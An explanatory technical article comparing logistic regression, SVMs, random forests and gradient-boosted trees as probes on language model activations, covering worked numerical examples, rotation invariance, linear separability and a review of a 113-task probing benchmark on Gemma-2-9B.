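# Comparing logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and gradient-boosted trees as probes on language model internals

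## What a probe is and how the four classifiers work

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing that text. To build one, researchers run the model on labeled examples, record its activations and train the classifier to predict the labels from them, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The label can be anything a person can mark, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a prompt is harmful. Probes are attractive as monitors because they take little extra compute, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. For instance, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini.

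Any classifier can serve as a probe. Four standard choices are logistic regression, support vector machines (SVMs), random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Logistic regression and the plain SVM separate two classes with a flat surface, while forests, boosted trees and SVMs with a kernel can learn boundaries that bend. If these more flexible classifiers predict a label much better than logistic regression or a plain SVM, the activations may hold the property in a form that no weighted sum can recover. If they do no better, a weighted sum is probably enough. These inferences can fail in many ways, and few studies have run all four families on the same activations.

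In 2015 two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, describes these as perhaps the earliest examples of probing. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probes" for linear classifiers trained on the layers of image-recognition networks, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Alain and Bengio used only linear probes because the training problem is convex, so a poor result can't be blamed on training getting stuck in a local minimum. Belinkov also describes a later experiment in which John Hewitt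 and Percy Liang trained probes on random labels, which a probe could learn only by memorising them. The gap between performance on real and random labels tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, which suggested that a flexible probe's accuracy might owe more to the probe than to the model.

### From text to a table of activations

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position it maintains a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The activation at a given layer and position is a list of d numbers, with d = 4,096 in many models of seven or eight billion parameters. A 200-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 6,400 residual-stream vectors, so the researcher has to choose which layers and positions to probe.

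Researchers often probe middle layers. Kramár and colleagues fix one middle layer in advance, while others probe every layer and pick the one that does best on validation data. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that linear probes tend to do best at intermediate layers, and that the reason is still an open problem.

As for position, one rule takes the last token of the prompt or answer. Most language models let each position draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one that can reflect the whole text. Mean pooling instead averages the vectors over all n positions:

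x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Averaging uses every token, but it can dilute a strong signal from just a few. If one token in a prompt of 1,000 has a score of 50 and the others have a score of 0, the mean is 0.05. Kramár and colleagues designed probes for long prompts that use the highest-scoring token or short window instead of the mean. Their comparison covered linear probes and several small neural networks on Gemini activations, but no SVMs or trees. For a linear probe, averaging the token vectors and scoring the result is equivalent to scoring each token and averaging the scores. This doesn't hold for nonlinear classifiers, so a study that compares classifier families needs to state whether it pooled before or after scoring.

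Each example becomes one row of a table. Two thousand questions with 4,096-number activations make a table of about 8.2 million numbers plus a column of labels, and all four classifiers can train on the same saved file. Reading saved activations can be much faster than recomputing them. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through their network but read 6,000 a second from disk.

Such a table often has more columns than rows, in which case a linear rule can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. Accuracy on the training rows therefore means very little, and every classifier needs some form of regularisation, a constraint that keeps it from fitting noise.

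Researchers usually also standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training rows only. This matters for SVMs and penalised logistic regression, which are sensitive to the scale of the columns. Rescaling a column only moves the split thresholds in a tree, but trees do depend heavily on the coordinate system used for the activations.

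The activation in this example has only three standardised coordinates, x = (2, −1, 0.5), to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The label is whether the model's answer was correct, and here it was.

### Logistic regression and the linear SVM

Logistic regression multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

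With w = (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) and b = 0.1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0, and p = 0.73. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so it is highest for confident mistakes. Here it is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the other label had been the true one, its probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

Training minimises the average log loss plus a penalty on large weights. For n examples with labels yᵢ of 1 or 0, the objective in scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, part of the guide to a widely used Python library, comes to

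(1/n) Σ [−yᵢ log pᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + ‖w‖² / (2nC)

The last term is the L2 penalty, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A smaller C means a stronger penalty. According to scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* page, the penalty is on by default with C = 1. A newer version of scikit-learn replaces C with alpha, which multiplies the penalty directly, so a larger alpha means a stronger penalty. The boundary lies where p = 0.5, or equivalently where w·x + b = 0, and is flat however many coordinates x has.

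A linear SVM computes the same kind of weighted sum but has a different notion of a good fit. It codes the labels as +1 and −1 and looks for the boundary with the widest margin on either side, at a price for every example that intrudes. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* states the problem in a general form, which for the linear case is to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ ζᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ζᵢ and ζᵢ ≥ 0

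The margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, so smaller weights mean a wider margin. The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of its side of the margin. If w = (0.5, 0.2, −0.4) and b = 0, the score of x is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, which puts it on the right side of the boundary but inside the margin, with a slack of 0.4. A correct answer with a score of 1.5 would have zero slack, and moving it further out would not move the boundary. Under log loss, every example has some effect on the boundary, however small.

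The 0.6 is a score, not a probability. It can rank examples, but converting it to a probability takes another step, usually Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the SVM's scores. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the result can contradict the SVM's own classification by giving an example on the positive side of the boundary a probability below 0.5.

### The RBF kernel

An SVM can bend its boundary by replacing the weighted sum of coordinates with a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel measures similarity as

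K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of a new activation is Σ yᵢαᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b. Training sets each αᵢ between 0 and C, and it is zero for every example safely outside the margin. The examples that remain are the support vectors.

Suppose there are two support vectors, a correct answer at (2, 0, 0.5) and an incorrect one at (0, −1, 0.5), each with α = 1, and let b = 0 and γ = 0.5. Their squared distances from x are 1 and 4, so their similarities to x are 0.61 and 0.14. The score is 0.61 − 0.14 = 0.47, again on the correct side.

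The setting γ decides how far the influence of one training example reaches, and the same value has a very different effect in 4,096 dimensions than in three. With 4,096 standardised columns, the squared distance between two unrelated examples averages about 8,192, twice the number of columns, so at γ = 0.5 every similarity would be practically zero. A workable γ is closer to one divided by the number of columns, and scikit-learn's documentation recommends searching over γ and C together on an exponentially spaced grid. If an RBF SVM does worse than logistic regression, a poorly chosen γ may be the reason. Kernel SVMs are also slow to train on large datasets, because training time in the standard implementation grows at a rate between the square and the cube of the number of examples.

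### Random forests and boosted trees

A decision tree sorts an example by a series of comparisons, each between one coordinate and a threshold. For x, the tree first checks whether coordinate 1 is above 0.7, which it is, and then whether coordinate 3 is above 0.9, which it is not. This brings x to a leaf, and the tree outputs the share of correct answers among the training examples in that leaf, say 0.9. The resulting boundary is shaped like a staircase, with each piece perpendicular to a coordinate axis.

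A single deep tree tends to overfit. A random forest grows many deep trees and adds randomness in two places, as scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, n random draws with replacement from the n training rows, which on average leaves out about 37% of the rows. At each split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the columns. For classification, the usual subset size is the square root of the total, or 64 columns out of 4,096. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, and averaging their outputs cancels some of them. If three trees give x probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, scikit-learn's forest outputs the average, 0.6. In the original algorithm, each tree votes for a class instead. Adding trees takes more time but seldom makes the predictions worse, and beyond some number it stops improving them.

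Gradient boosting grows its trees one after another, and each new tree fits the errors that the earlier ones left. The update, in the documentation of scikit-learn, is

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν hₘ(x)

Here F is a running score, hₘ is the new tree and ν is the learning rate. Under log loss the new tree fits yᵢ − pᵢ, the gap between each label and its current probability. If half the training answers are correct, the score starts at 0 and every example has p = 0.5, so the gap for x is 0.5. If the first tree sends x to a leaf with nine correct answers and one incorrect answer, the mean gap in that leaf is 0.4. With ν = 0.1, the score of x rises to 0.04. The squeezing function from logistic regression turns this score into a probability of 0.51, leaving a gap of 0.49 for the second tree to fit. Real boosted models take many such small steps.

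A lower learning rate needs more trees but tends to give better test results. The common advice is to set it at 0.1 or less and stop adding trees once the validation loss stops falling. Boosted trees are usually shallow, and a tree of depth h can combine at most h coordinates along any one path. XGBoost, a popular implementation, also uses the curvature of the loss to set the leaf values.

| Classifier | Boundary | Output | Main settings |
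|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Flat | Probability | C (smaller means smaller weights) |
| Linear SVM | Flat | Score | C (smaller tolerates more intrusions into the margin) |
| SVM with RBF kernel | Curved | Score | C; γ (larger makes each example's influence more local) |
| Random forest | Stepped | Probability, averaged over trees | Number of trees; columns per split; depth |
| Boosted trees | Stepped | Probability | Learning rate; number of trees; depth |

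Whether any of these probabilities match the frequencies that people then observe is a separate matter, calibration.

### Testing on held-out examples

Researchers normally divide the rows into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as C and the layer, and a test set that they use once at the end. When there are few rows, cross-validation makes better use of them. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been the test set once, and average the five results. If they also use these five tests to choose the settings, the average comes out too high, so they need to split each training portion again for tuning.

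Near-duplicates in different splits cause similar trouble. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models that take both images and text. They kept all questions about an image and its noisy copies in the same split, because otherwise a probe could score well by recognising the picture. Kramár and colleagues let no prompt appear in more than one split. They also drew all their test sets from different distributions than the training data, and such out-of-distribution tests are much harder to pass.

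Accuracy depends on where one puts the threshold between the two classes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice. It equals the probability that a random positive example has a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Take four answers, two correct with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one:

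- 0.9 against 0.6: right order
- 0.9 against 0.2: right order
- 0.4 against 0.6: wrong order
- 0.4 against 0.2: right order

The probe scores the positive example higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75 (a tie would count as half). Its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 50%, because it misclassifies the positive example scored 0.4 and the negative example scored 0.6.

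Dividing all four scores by ten doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. But the scores are now far too low as probabilities, and the average log loss rises from 0.54 to 1.43, which is worse than the 0.69 from answering 0.5 every time. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it allows a direct comparison between an SVM's raw scores and a forest's probabilities, but it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate.

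### Available information and used information

A property is linearly available, at a given layer and on a given dataset, if a linear probe predicts it on held-out data about as well as any tested nonlinear probe does. This claim depends on which nonlinear probes were tested and how well they were tuned, since a badly tuned RBF SVM is easy to match and an untested probe might have done better. "About as well" needs a margin wide enough to cover the variation between splits. The linear probe must also clearly beat chance, because two probes with an AUROC of 0.5 also perform equally well.

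Lee and colleagues propose an absolute test instead: a feature is linearly represented if some linear map keeps the expected loss below a tolerance, for a given model, location inside it, feature and data distribution. This test can disagree with the comparative one. If the tolerance is an error rate of 15%, a feature that a linear probe predicts with 90% accuracy passes the absolute test, but it fails the comparative test if XGBoost reaches 97%. If both classifiers reach 70%, the feature fails the absolute test and passes the comparative one. It therefore makes sense to report the linear probe's accuracy alongside the comparison.

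A probe's accuracy also depends on how one defines the feature. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. With the original labels, a nonlinear probe might have closed much of the gap, and a reader could then have concluded that the model stores the board nonlinearly.

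Linear availability depends on the form of information, not its amount. Alain and Bengio's linear probes improved with depth, even though a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. The network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear probe can use. In a transformer, the limit on information applies to all token positions together, since a single position can gain information as layers copy it from other tokens.

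A successful probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked their models yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered the sphere's size and material with near-perfect accuracy, along with properties of objects in the background, although the models needed none of this information to answer. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between whether a representation forms, which probes can test, and whether the model uses it.

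To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. Belinkov reviews two such experiments. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Yanai Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for a grammatical property, projecting each probe's directions out of the activations before training the next, and then measured how much worse the model predicted words. Removing a property that probes could read easily did not always make the predictions much worse. Replacing logistic regression with XGBoost cannot show whether the model uses a property, because both classifiers train only on activations and labels, not on what the model later computes from those activations.

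## A worked example: one direction spread over 4,096 coordinates

An artificial dataset makes the effect of the coordinate system easy to measure, because anyone can calculate its best possible accuracy in advance. Each example is a vector of d = 4,096 numbers, the length of a typical activation, and belongs with equal probability to class y = +1 or class y = −1. It has the form

x = 2yu + ε

where u is a fixed vector of length 1 and ε is noise, drawn separately for each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two classes form round clouds whose centres lie 4 units apart along u, so a flat boundary is the best possible one.

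### One signal, two orientations

The best classifier projects x onto u and checks the sign. The projection u·x equals 2y plus noise with standard deviation 1, so a positive example lands on the wrong side only when the noise falls below −2. The classifier's accuracy is therefore Φ(2) = 97.7% whichever way u points, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

The accuracy of a decision tree split depends heavily on how u is spread over the coordinates, because the split uses only one of them. Suppose that u has the same value in every coordinate. Its length is 1, so that value is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, and the class means in each coordinate are ±2/64, or about ±0.031. The noise in each coordinate still has standard deviation 1, so the best threshold, 0, gives an accuracy of Φ(0.031) = 51.2%. If u instead lies entirely along the first coordinate, the class means there are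 ±2 and a split on that coordinate reaches the full 97.7%. If u is spread equally over k coordinates, a split on any one of them has an accuracy of Φ(2/√k).

| Coordinates that share u | Class means in each | Best single split | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 4 | ±1 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 64 | ±0.25 | 59.9% | 97.7% |
| 1,024 | ±0.063 | 52.5% | 97.7% |
| 4,096 | ±0.031 | 51.2% | 97.7% |

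Trees do only slightly better when the direction is chosen at random instead of spread perfectly evenly. The largest coordinate of a random direction is usually a little under four times 1/64, which raises the accuracy of the best single split to about 55%.

### What forests and boosting recover

Forests and boosted trees combine many splits, so they can accumulate weak signals from many coordinates. When the direction is spread evenly, the sum of k coordinates has class means of ±k/32 and noise with standard deviation √k, so its accuracy is Φ(√k/32). This gives 69.1% for 256 coordinates, 84.1% for 1,024 and 97.7% for all 4,096. Splits do somewhat worse than sums because a split records which side of the threshold a value falls on, but not how far it is from the threshold. A majority vote over the signs of all 4,096 coordinates is right 94.5% of the time. Boosting can close most of the remaining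 gap by placing several thresholds on each coordinate, so that the combined steps approximate a linear function.

The formula also limits the accuracy of any tree ensemble on this dataset, because an ensemble can't beat the best rule that uses the same number of coordinates. A single path of ten splits can reach at most 53.9%. A forest of 100 trees of that depth uses at most 1,000 coordinates for any one example, which limits it to 83.8%. For 100 boosted trees of depth 6, the limits are 600 coordinates and 77.8%. Adding trees raises the accuracy limit, but with 100 trees it is still well below the accuracy of a linear probe.

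Those ceilings assume that each side of every split is assigned to the correct class, which a model has to learn from data. With n training examples, the observed class difference in a coordinate has the right sign with probability Φ(√n/32), which is 84.1% for 1,024 examples but only 57.0% in a tree node that holds 32. Trees pick the coordinates with the largest observed differences, which makes the sign more reliable than this, but splits deep in a tree still rest on few examples. Estimating the signs of all 4,096 votes from 1,024 examples lowers the accuracy of the majority vote from 94.5% to 86.2%.

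Limited data also reduces a linear probe's accuracy, though by less. One such probe points along the difference between the two class means in the training set, which is the direction logistic regression approaches under a very strong L2 penalty. Its accuracy is about Φ(4/√(4 + d/n)), or 92.1% with 1,024 examples. This is about six points higher than the accuracy of the voting splits on the same data, even though both methods can represent the signal.

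Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved a related result for single trees. They considered outcomes that are a sum of smooth functions, each of one coordinate, where only a few coordinates matter. The simplest case is a weighted sum of coordinates. For a large class of tree algorithms, the squared error on such outcomes is much worse than the best rate any method can achieve.

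### Rotation

A rotation alone turns the concentrated signal into the diffuse one. It replaces every x with Mx, where MᵀM = I, and preserves lengths, distances and dot products. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test examples together doesn't change its predictions.

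Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has this property. Ng proves this by comparing any weights w on the original data with the weights Mw on the rotated data. Since (Mw)·(Mx) = w·x, both give the same predicted probabilities and therefore the same log loss. Mw is also as long as w, so the penalty is the same. The best weights for the rotated data are therefore the best weights for the original data, rotated, and the predictions match. An SVM with an RBF kernel is also invariant, because its kernel depends only on distances between examples. Decision trees lack this invariance because they split on individual coordinates, which a rotation mixes.

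Rotational invariance can also be a disadvantage when only one coordinate matters. Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant algorithm, there are problems where a threshold on one coordinate determines the label, but the number of training examples the algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to the number of coordinates. In simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant coordinate, the error of L2 logistic regression approached 50% as the number of coordinates rose towards 1,000. An L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and sets many of them to zero, kept the error low.

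The same thing happens in the worked example when u lies along the first coordinate. With 1,024 training examples, the difference-of-means probe still scores 92.1%, because rotation does not affect it. A tree that finds the right column scores close to 97.7%. Trees can therefore beat an L2 linear probe by more than five points on a purely linear signal, so a forest outperforming a linear probe does not prove nonlinearity either.

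The best-known experiment on rotation used ordinary tables, not activations. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared random forests, gradient boosting and XGBoost with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets, with training sets of up to about 10,000 rows in the main comparison. Each model's settings were tuned on each dataset with about 400 rounds of random search, and the tree models performed better at every search budget. When the classification datasets with numerical columns were randomly rotated, the neural networks ranked above the trees. Only the ResNets, simple networks with skip connections, kept their original accuracy. Accuracy fell by less when the less important half of the columns was dropped before rotating, which suggests that much of the loss came from mixing useful columns with useless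 ones.

*TabPFN* (2022) reports a similar test in which boosted trees were highly sensitive to rotation and MLPs were not. The usual explanation is that a column such as age or weight means something by itself, and a tree can use this until a rotation mixes the columns.

The result only partly carries over to probing. Neither rotation test ranked logistic regression or SVMs. Grinsztajn and colleagues also excluded datasets on which logistic regression came within 5% of both a ResNet and boosted trees, which biased the benchmark towards nonlinear problems. Their numerical classification tables had 5 to 54 columns, and they required at least ten rows per column. By contrast, a probing dataset with 2,000 rows and 4,096 columns has about half a row per column.

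### The coordinates of the residual stream

Whether activations resemble the original tables or the rotated ones depends on whether single coordinates of the residual stream carry meaning. The architecture gives no strong reason to expect that they do. Ashkboos and colleagues proved in 2024 that rotating the activations between a transformer's blocks doesn't change the model's output if one adjusts the weights to match. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that each matrix that reads from the residual stream undoes the rotation, and each matrix that writes to it reapplies the rotation. *ARO* (2026) describes this as one global symmetry that links all layers.

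The theorem depends on how the model normalises its activations. RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, commutes with rotations once its learned scale factors have been moved into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), one can rewrite a LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm model and then rotate it.

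Two models can therefore produce identical text while a random forest reaches quite different accuracies on their activations. Logistic regression on the unscaled activations would score the same on both, but a forest's score depends on the coordinate system as well as the property. This example doesn't prove that trained models spread every property evenly, since training may still favour particular coordinates.

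### Principal components and standardisation

One remedy is to choose new coordinates from the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. In the worked example, the variance along u is 5, with 1 from the noise and 4 from the gap between the classes. The variance in every direction perpendicular to u is 1. With unlimited data, the first component is u, and one split on it scores 97.7%. With 1,024 examples, the estimated component is about 52 degrees from u, according to a standard approximation for high-dimensional PCA. A split on it scores about 89%, compared with 51.2% on a raw coordinate.

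This works because the label happens to lie along the direction of greatest variance. PCA ignores labels, and in real activations the topic or length of a prompt may vary far more than the property of interest, so a researcher who keeps only the top 50 components could discard the signal. PCA does make the comparison less arbitrary, because its components rotate with the data. A forest trained on them gets the same inputs however the activations were rotated, except that some signs may flip. Ng lists pipelines that begin with PCA among the rotationally invariant algorithms.

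Some forests change coordinates as part of building each tree. Rotation forests apply PCA to random groups of columns, separately for each tree, and other variants split on weighted sums of several coordinates. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015) notes that rotation forests are typically more accurate than ordinary ones, which remain more common, perhaps because they train faster. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) adds that optimising a weighted sum at every node takes more computation, while random or unsupervised projections may miss the predictive directions. In the worked example, random weights would gain little, because a random combination of coordinates typically has about the same signal-to-noise ratio as a single coordinate.

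Standardising each column breaks the rotation invariance of penalised logistic regression and RBF SVMs, so the two orientations of u lead to different probes even though they hold the same information. When u lies along the first coordinate, that column has a variance of 5. Standardising divides the column's values by √5 and moves the class means from ±2 to ±0.89. Logistic regression then needs a larger weight to use the column, which increases the penalty. When u spreads evenly over all the coordinates, every column has a variance of about 1.001 and standardising changes almost nothing.

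There are still good reasons to standardise. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on logistic probes with a tuned L2 penalty, standardises to keep a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the choice of penalty. Dividing the whole table by one common number would preserve the invariance but would not solve that problem.

### An exclusive-or label

The example so far has favoured linear probes. In the opposite case, x₁ and x₂ each have a mean of +2 or −2, chosen independently, with the same unit noise as before. The label is an exclusive-or, positive when exactly one of the two means is positive. The four combinations form clusters at the corners of a square, with the positive labels on one diagonal and the negative labels on the other.

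Both classes now have a mean of zero in every coordinate. Any weighted sum is symmetric around zero within each class, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Given unlimited data, logistic regression sets all its weights to zero. A line that cuts off one corner of the square would reach an accuracy of about 70%, but minimising log loss doesn't produce that line.

A tree can split on x₁ at 0 and then split each half on x₂ at 0. It is correct when the noise flips neither sign or both, which happens with probability 0.977² + 0.023² ≈ 95.6%, and no classifier can do better. With only these two coordinates, a well-tuned RBF SVM also comes close, because nearby examples mostly share a label. Here the accuracy gap between linear and nonlinear probes does reflect the form of the signal.

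The result changes when x₁ and x₂ are 2 columns out of 4,096 and the rest are noise. Standard trees are greedy, meaning they choose the split that helps most immediately. Neither x₁ nor x₂ helps by itself, so the first split is in effect a random choice of column, with a 1 in 2,048 chance of picking one of the two. Column x₂ becomes useful only after a split on x₁, and only within that branch. About one in 200 paths of ten random splits includes either column.

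Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, made this argument rigorous for columns that take the values +1 and −1 at random. To learn exclusive-or, greedy trees and random forests need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of columns. The best tree of any shape would need a number that grows only logarithmically, but finding it is computationally infeasible.

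Trees need fewer examples when an interaction builds on simpler effects. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, the first two terms lead the tree to split on x₁ and x₂, after which it can detect the effect of x₃. If the first term shrinks to αx₁, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α², up to the exponential limit. Tan and colleagues also cite a proof that a two-layer neural network can learn exclusive-or from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of columns, so an MLP probe might find a signal that a forest misses.

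Random forests can also struggle when there are very few columns. *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests* (Blum, Hiabu and colleagues, 2024) simulated a numerical outcome with six inputs, where two mattered only through their product and the other four had linear effects. With 500 examples and tuned settings, the mean squared error was 0.518 for a random forest and 0.151 for interaction forests, which can split on two columns at once. Even with a million examples, the random forest had a larger error than the interaction forest had with 5,000. Changing how many columns the random forest considered at each split did not solve the problem.

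The 4,094 noise columns cause a different problem for an RBF SVM. The squared distance between two examples from the same cluster again averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of about 181. Moving one of them to a neighbouring cluster, which flips its label, adds only 16 to that average. The kernel's similarities are therefore almost entirely noise, and a few thousand examples are unlikely to be enough.

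Rotation matters here too, and it can help trees. Turning the square by 45 degrees places two clusters of one class on each axis. A single split can then separate one cluster from the rest and reach about 70% accuracy, which no single split could do before. This makes a greedy tree more likely to choose that split. If the rotation instead spreads both directions over all 4,096 coordinates, a forest is very unlikely to find the pattern.

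### More coordinates than examples

Four corners of a square are also the smallest case in which a flat boundary in the plane can fail. Any three points that don't lie on a line can be split by a straight line, whatever their labels. In d dimensions, the same is true of any d + 1 points in general position, which means that no point lies in the flat surface through the others. To see why, ask for weights w and a constant b that satisfy

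w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every example, with each yᵢ equal to +1 or −1. These are at most d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. General position makes the equations independent, so a solution exists for every choice of labels.

With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can therefore fit any labeling of up to 4,097 such examples perfectly. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that half of all possible labelings are still separable at twice that number, or 8,194 examples. On 2,000 rows of the exclusive-or data, a linear probe would use the noise columns to classify every training example correctly, but would perform at chance on new ones. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotation leaves linear separability unchanged, so rotating the data would not help detect this overfitting.

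Gao and colleagues checked how often this happens with real activations. They took last-token activations from 28 layers for six datasets, standardised them and trained linear SVMs with very weak regularisation (C of 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸). They counted a layer as separable if any of the three SVMs made no training errors. By this test, 152 of the 168 dataset-layer pairs (90.5%) were separable, ranging from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact, a set of factual statements, to all 28 for sarcastic headlines. The perceptron, an older linear algorithm, separated 144 pairs. Many SVM runs stopped with convergence warnings, so Gao and colleagues treat the test as a diagnostic. But a run with no training errors proves separability, so early stopping could only have made the count of 152 too low.

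Separability had little to do with performance on new examples. The classes were separable in 26 of 28 layers for both Cities, a dataset of statements about where cities are, and HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech. Across six language models, the tuned logistic probes at the best validation layer reached test accuracies of 98.8 to 99.9% on Cities but only 74.1 to 79.0% on HateXplain. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, likewise found that linear SVMs could fit part-of-speech labels perfectly on four of five sets of word embeddings. They cautioned that a perfect fit does not mean that the task is easy or that a linear classifier is the best choice.

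On separable data, regularisation determines which of the many perfect boundaries the probe learns. Without a penalty, logistic regression can always lower its training loss by increasing its weights, which also pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues found that tuning the L2 penalty raised average test accuracy at the best layer by 3.1 percentage points over a fixed setting equivalent to scikit-learn's default of C = 1. They also varied the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and found that accuracy largely followed the ratio of examples to coordinates. Their accuracy comparison included no forests, boosted trees or RBF SVMs, but a three-point difference from tuning alone could easily change which family scores highest.

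This limits what a researcher can conclude when a forest, or XGBoost on real activations, scores lower than logistic regression. A label might follow a diffuse direction in most prompts and an exclusive-or of two other directions in the rest. Logistic regression would pick up the diffuse direction, while a forest trained on 1,024 examples would recover only part of it and probably miss the exclusive-or. The forest would score lower even though the activations contain a nonlinear signal that neither classifier found.

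## 113 datasets: logistic regression against XGBoost and three other probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) contains probably the broadest comparison of classifier families on language model activations, although the research was about whether sparse autoencoders help with probing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer vector, here with 16,000 to a million entries, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each entry, or latent, tracks a single concept. To judge probes on latents, Kantamneni and colleagues needed strong ordinary probes for comparison, so they trained five kinds on raw activations for 113 tasks. The five included logistic regression and XGBoost, but no SVM or random forest.

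### Tasks and activations

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text. Some are about facts the text doesn't state, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a place is in Manhattan. Others are about whether a tweet is happy, whether one sentence follows from another, whether the phrase "living room" occurs, or whether a headline ran on the front page. Prompts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long.

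Kantamneni and colleagues ran the prompts through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and saved the activation at the last token, a vector of about 3,500 numbers. They used layer 20 for every task because the ordinary probes did best there. Each probe trained on 1,024 examples, or on all the dataset had available if it had fewer. The test sets had at least 100 examples and 1,945 on average.

The researchers repeated the core experiments on layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and again found no advantage for SAE probes. This replication did not address the ranking of the five ordinary probes, so the ranking results below come from one layer of one model.

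### Ten settings per probe

Two of the five probes are new here. PCA regression reduces the activation to its top principal components and fits a logistic regression without a penalty to them. K-nearest neighbours (KNN) classifies an example by the labels of the training examples closest to it. Every method got ten settings per task, from these ranges:

| Probe | Range | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (L2) | C from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ | Grid |
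| PCA regression | 1 to 100 components, or fewer if there are fewer examples | Grid |
| KNN | Up to 100 neighbours, or one fewer than the number of examples if that is smaller | Grid |
| XGBoost | 50 to 250 trees; depth 2 to 5; learning rate 0.001 to 0.1; 70 to 100% of rows and of columns per tree; L1 and L2 penalties 0.001 to 10; minimum child weight 1 to 9 | Random |
| MLP | 1 to 3 hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units; learning rate 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²; weight decay 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² | Random |

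Ten tries are plenty for tuning logistic regression's one setting but few for XGBoost's eight. For logistic regression, neighbouring values of C differ by a factor of about 13, which is close enough to find a reasonable penalty. For XGBoost, the number of trees and the depth alone can combine in 20 ways, and about half of the random draws would have a learning rate below 0.01. At such rates each tree changes the running score so little that the next tree is fitted to almost the same errors and tends to split on the same coordinates, and 250 trees may not be enough to compensate. Grinsztajn and colleagues, by comparison, gave each of their models about 400 tries.

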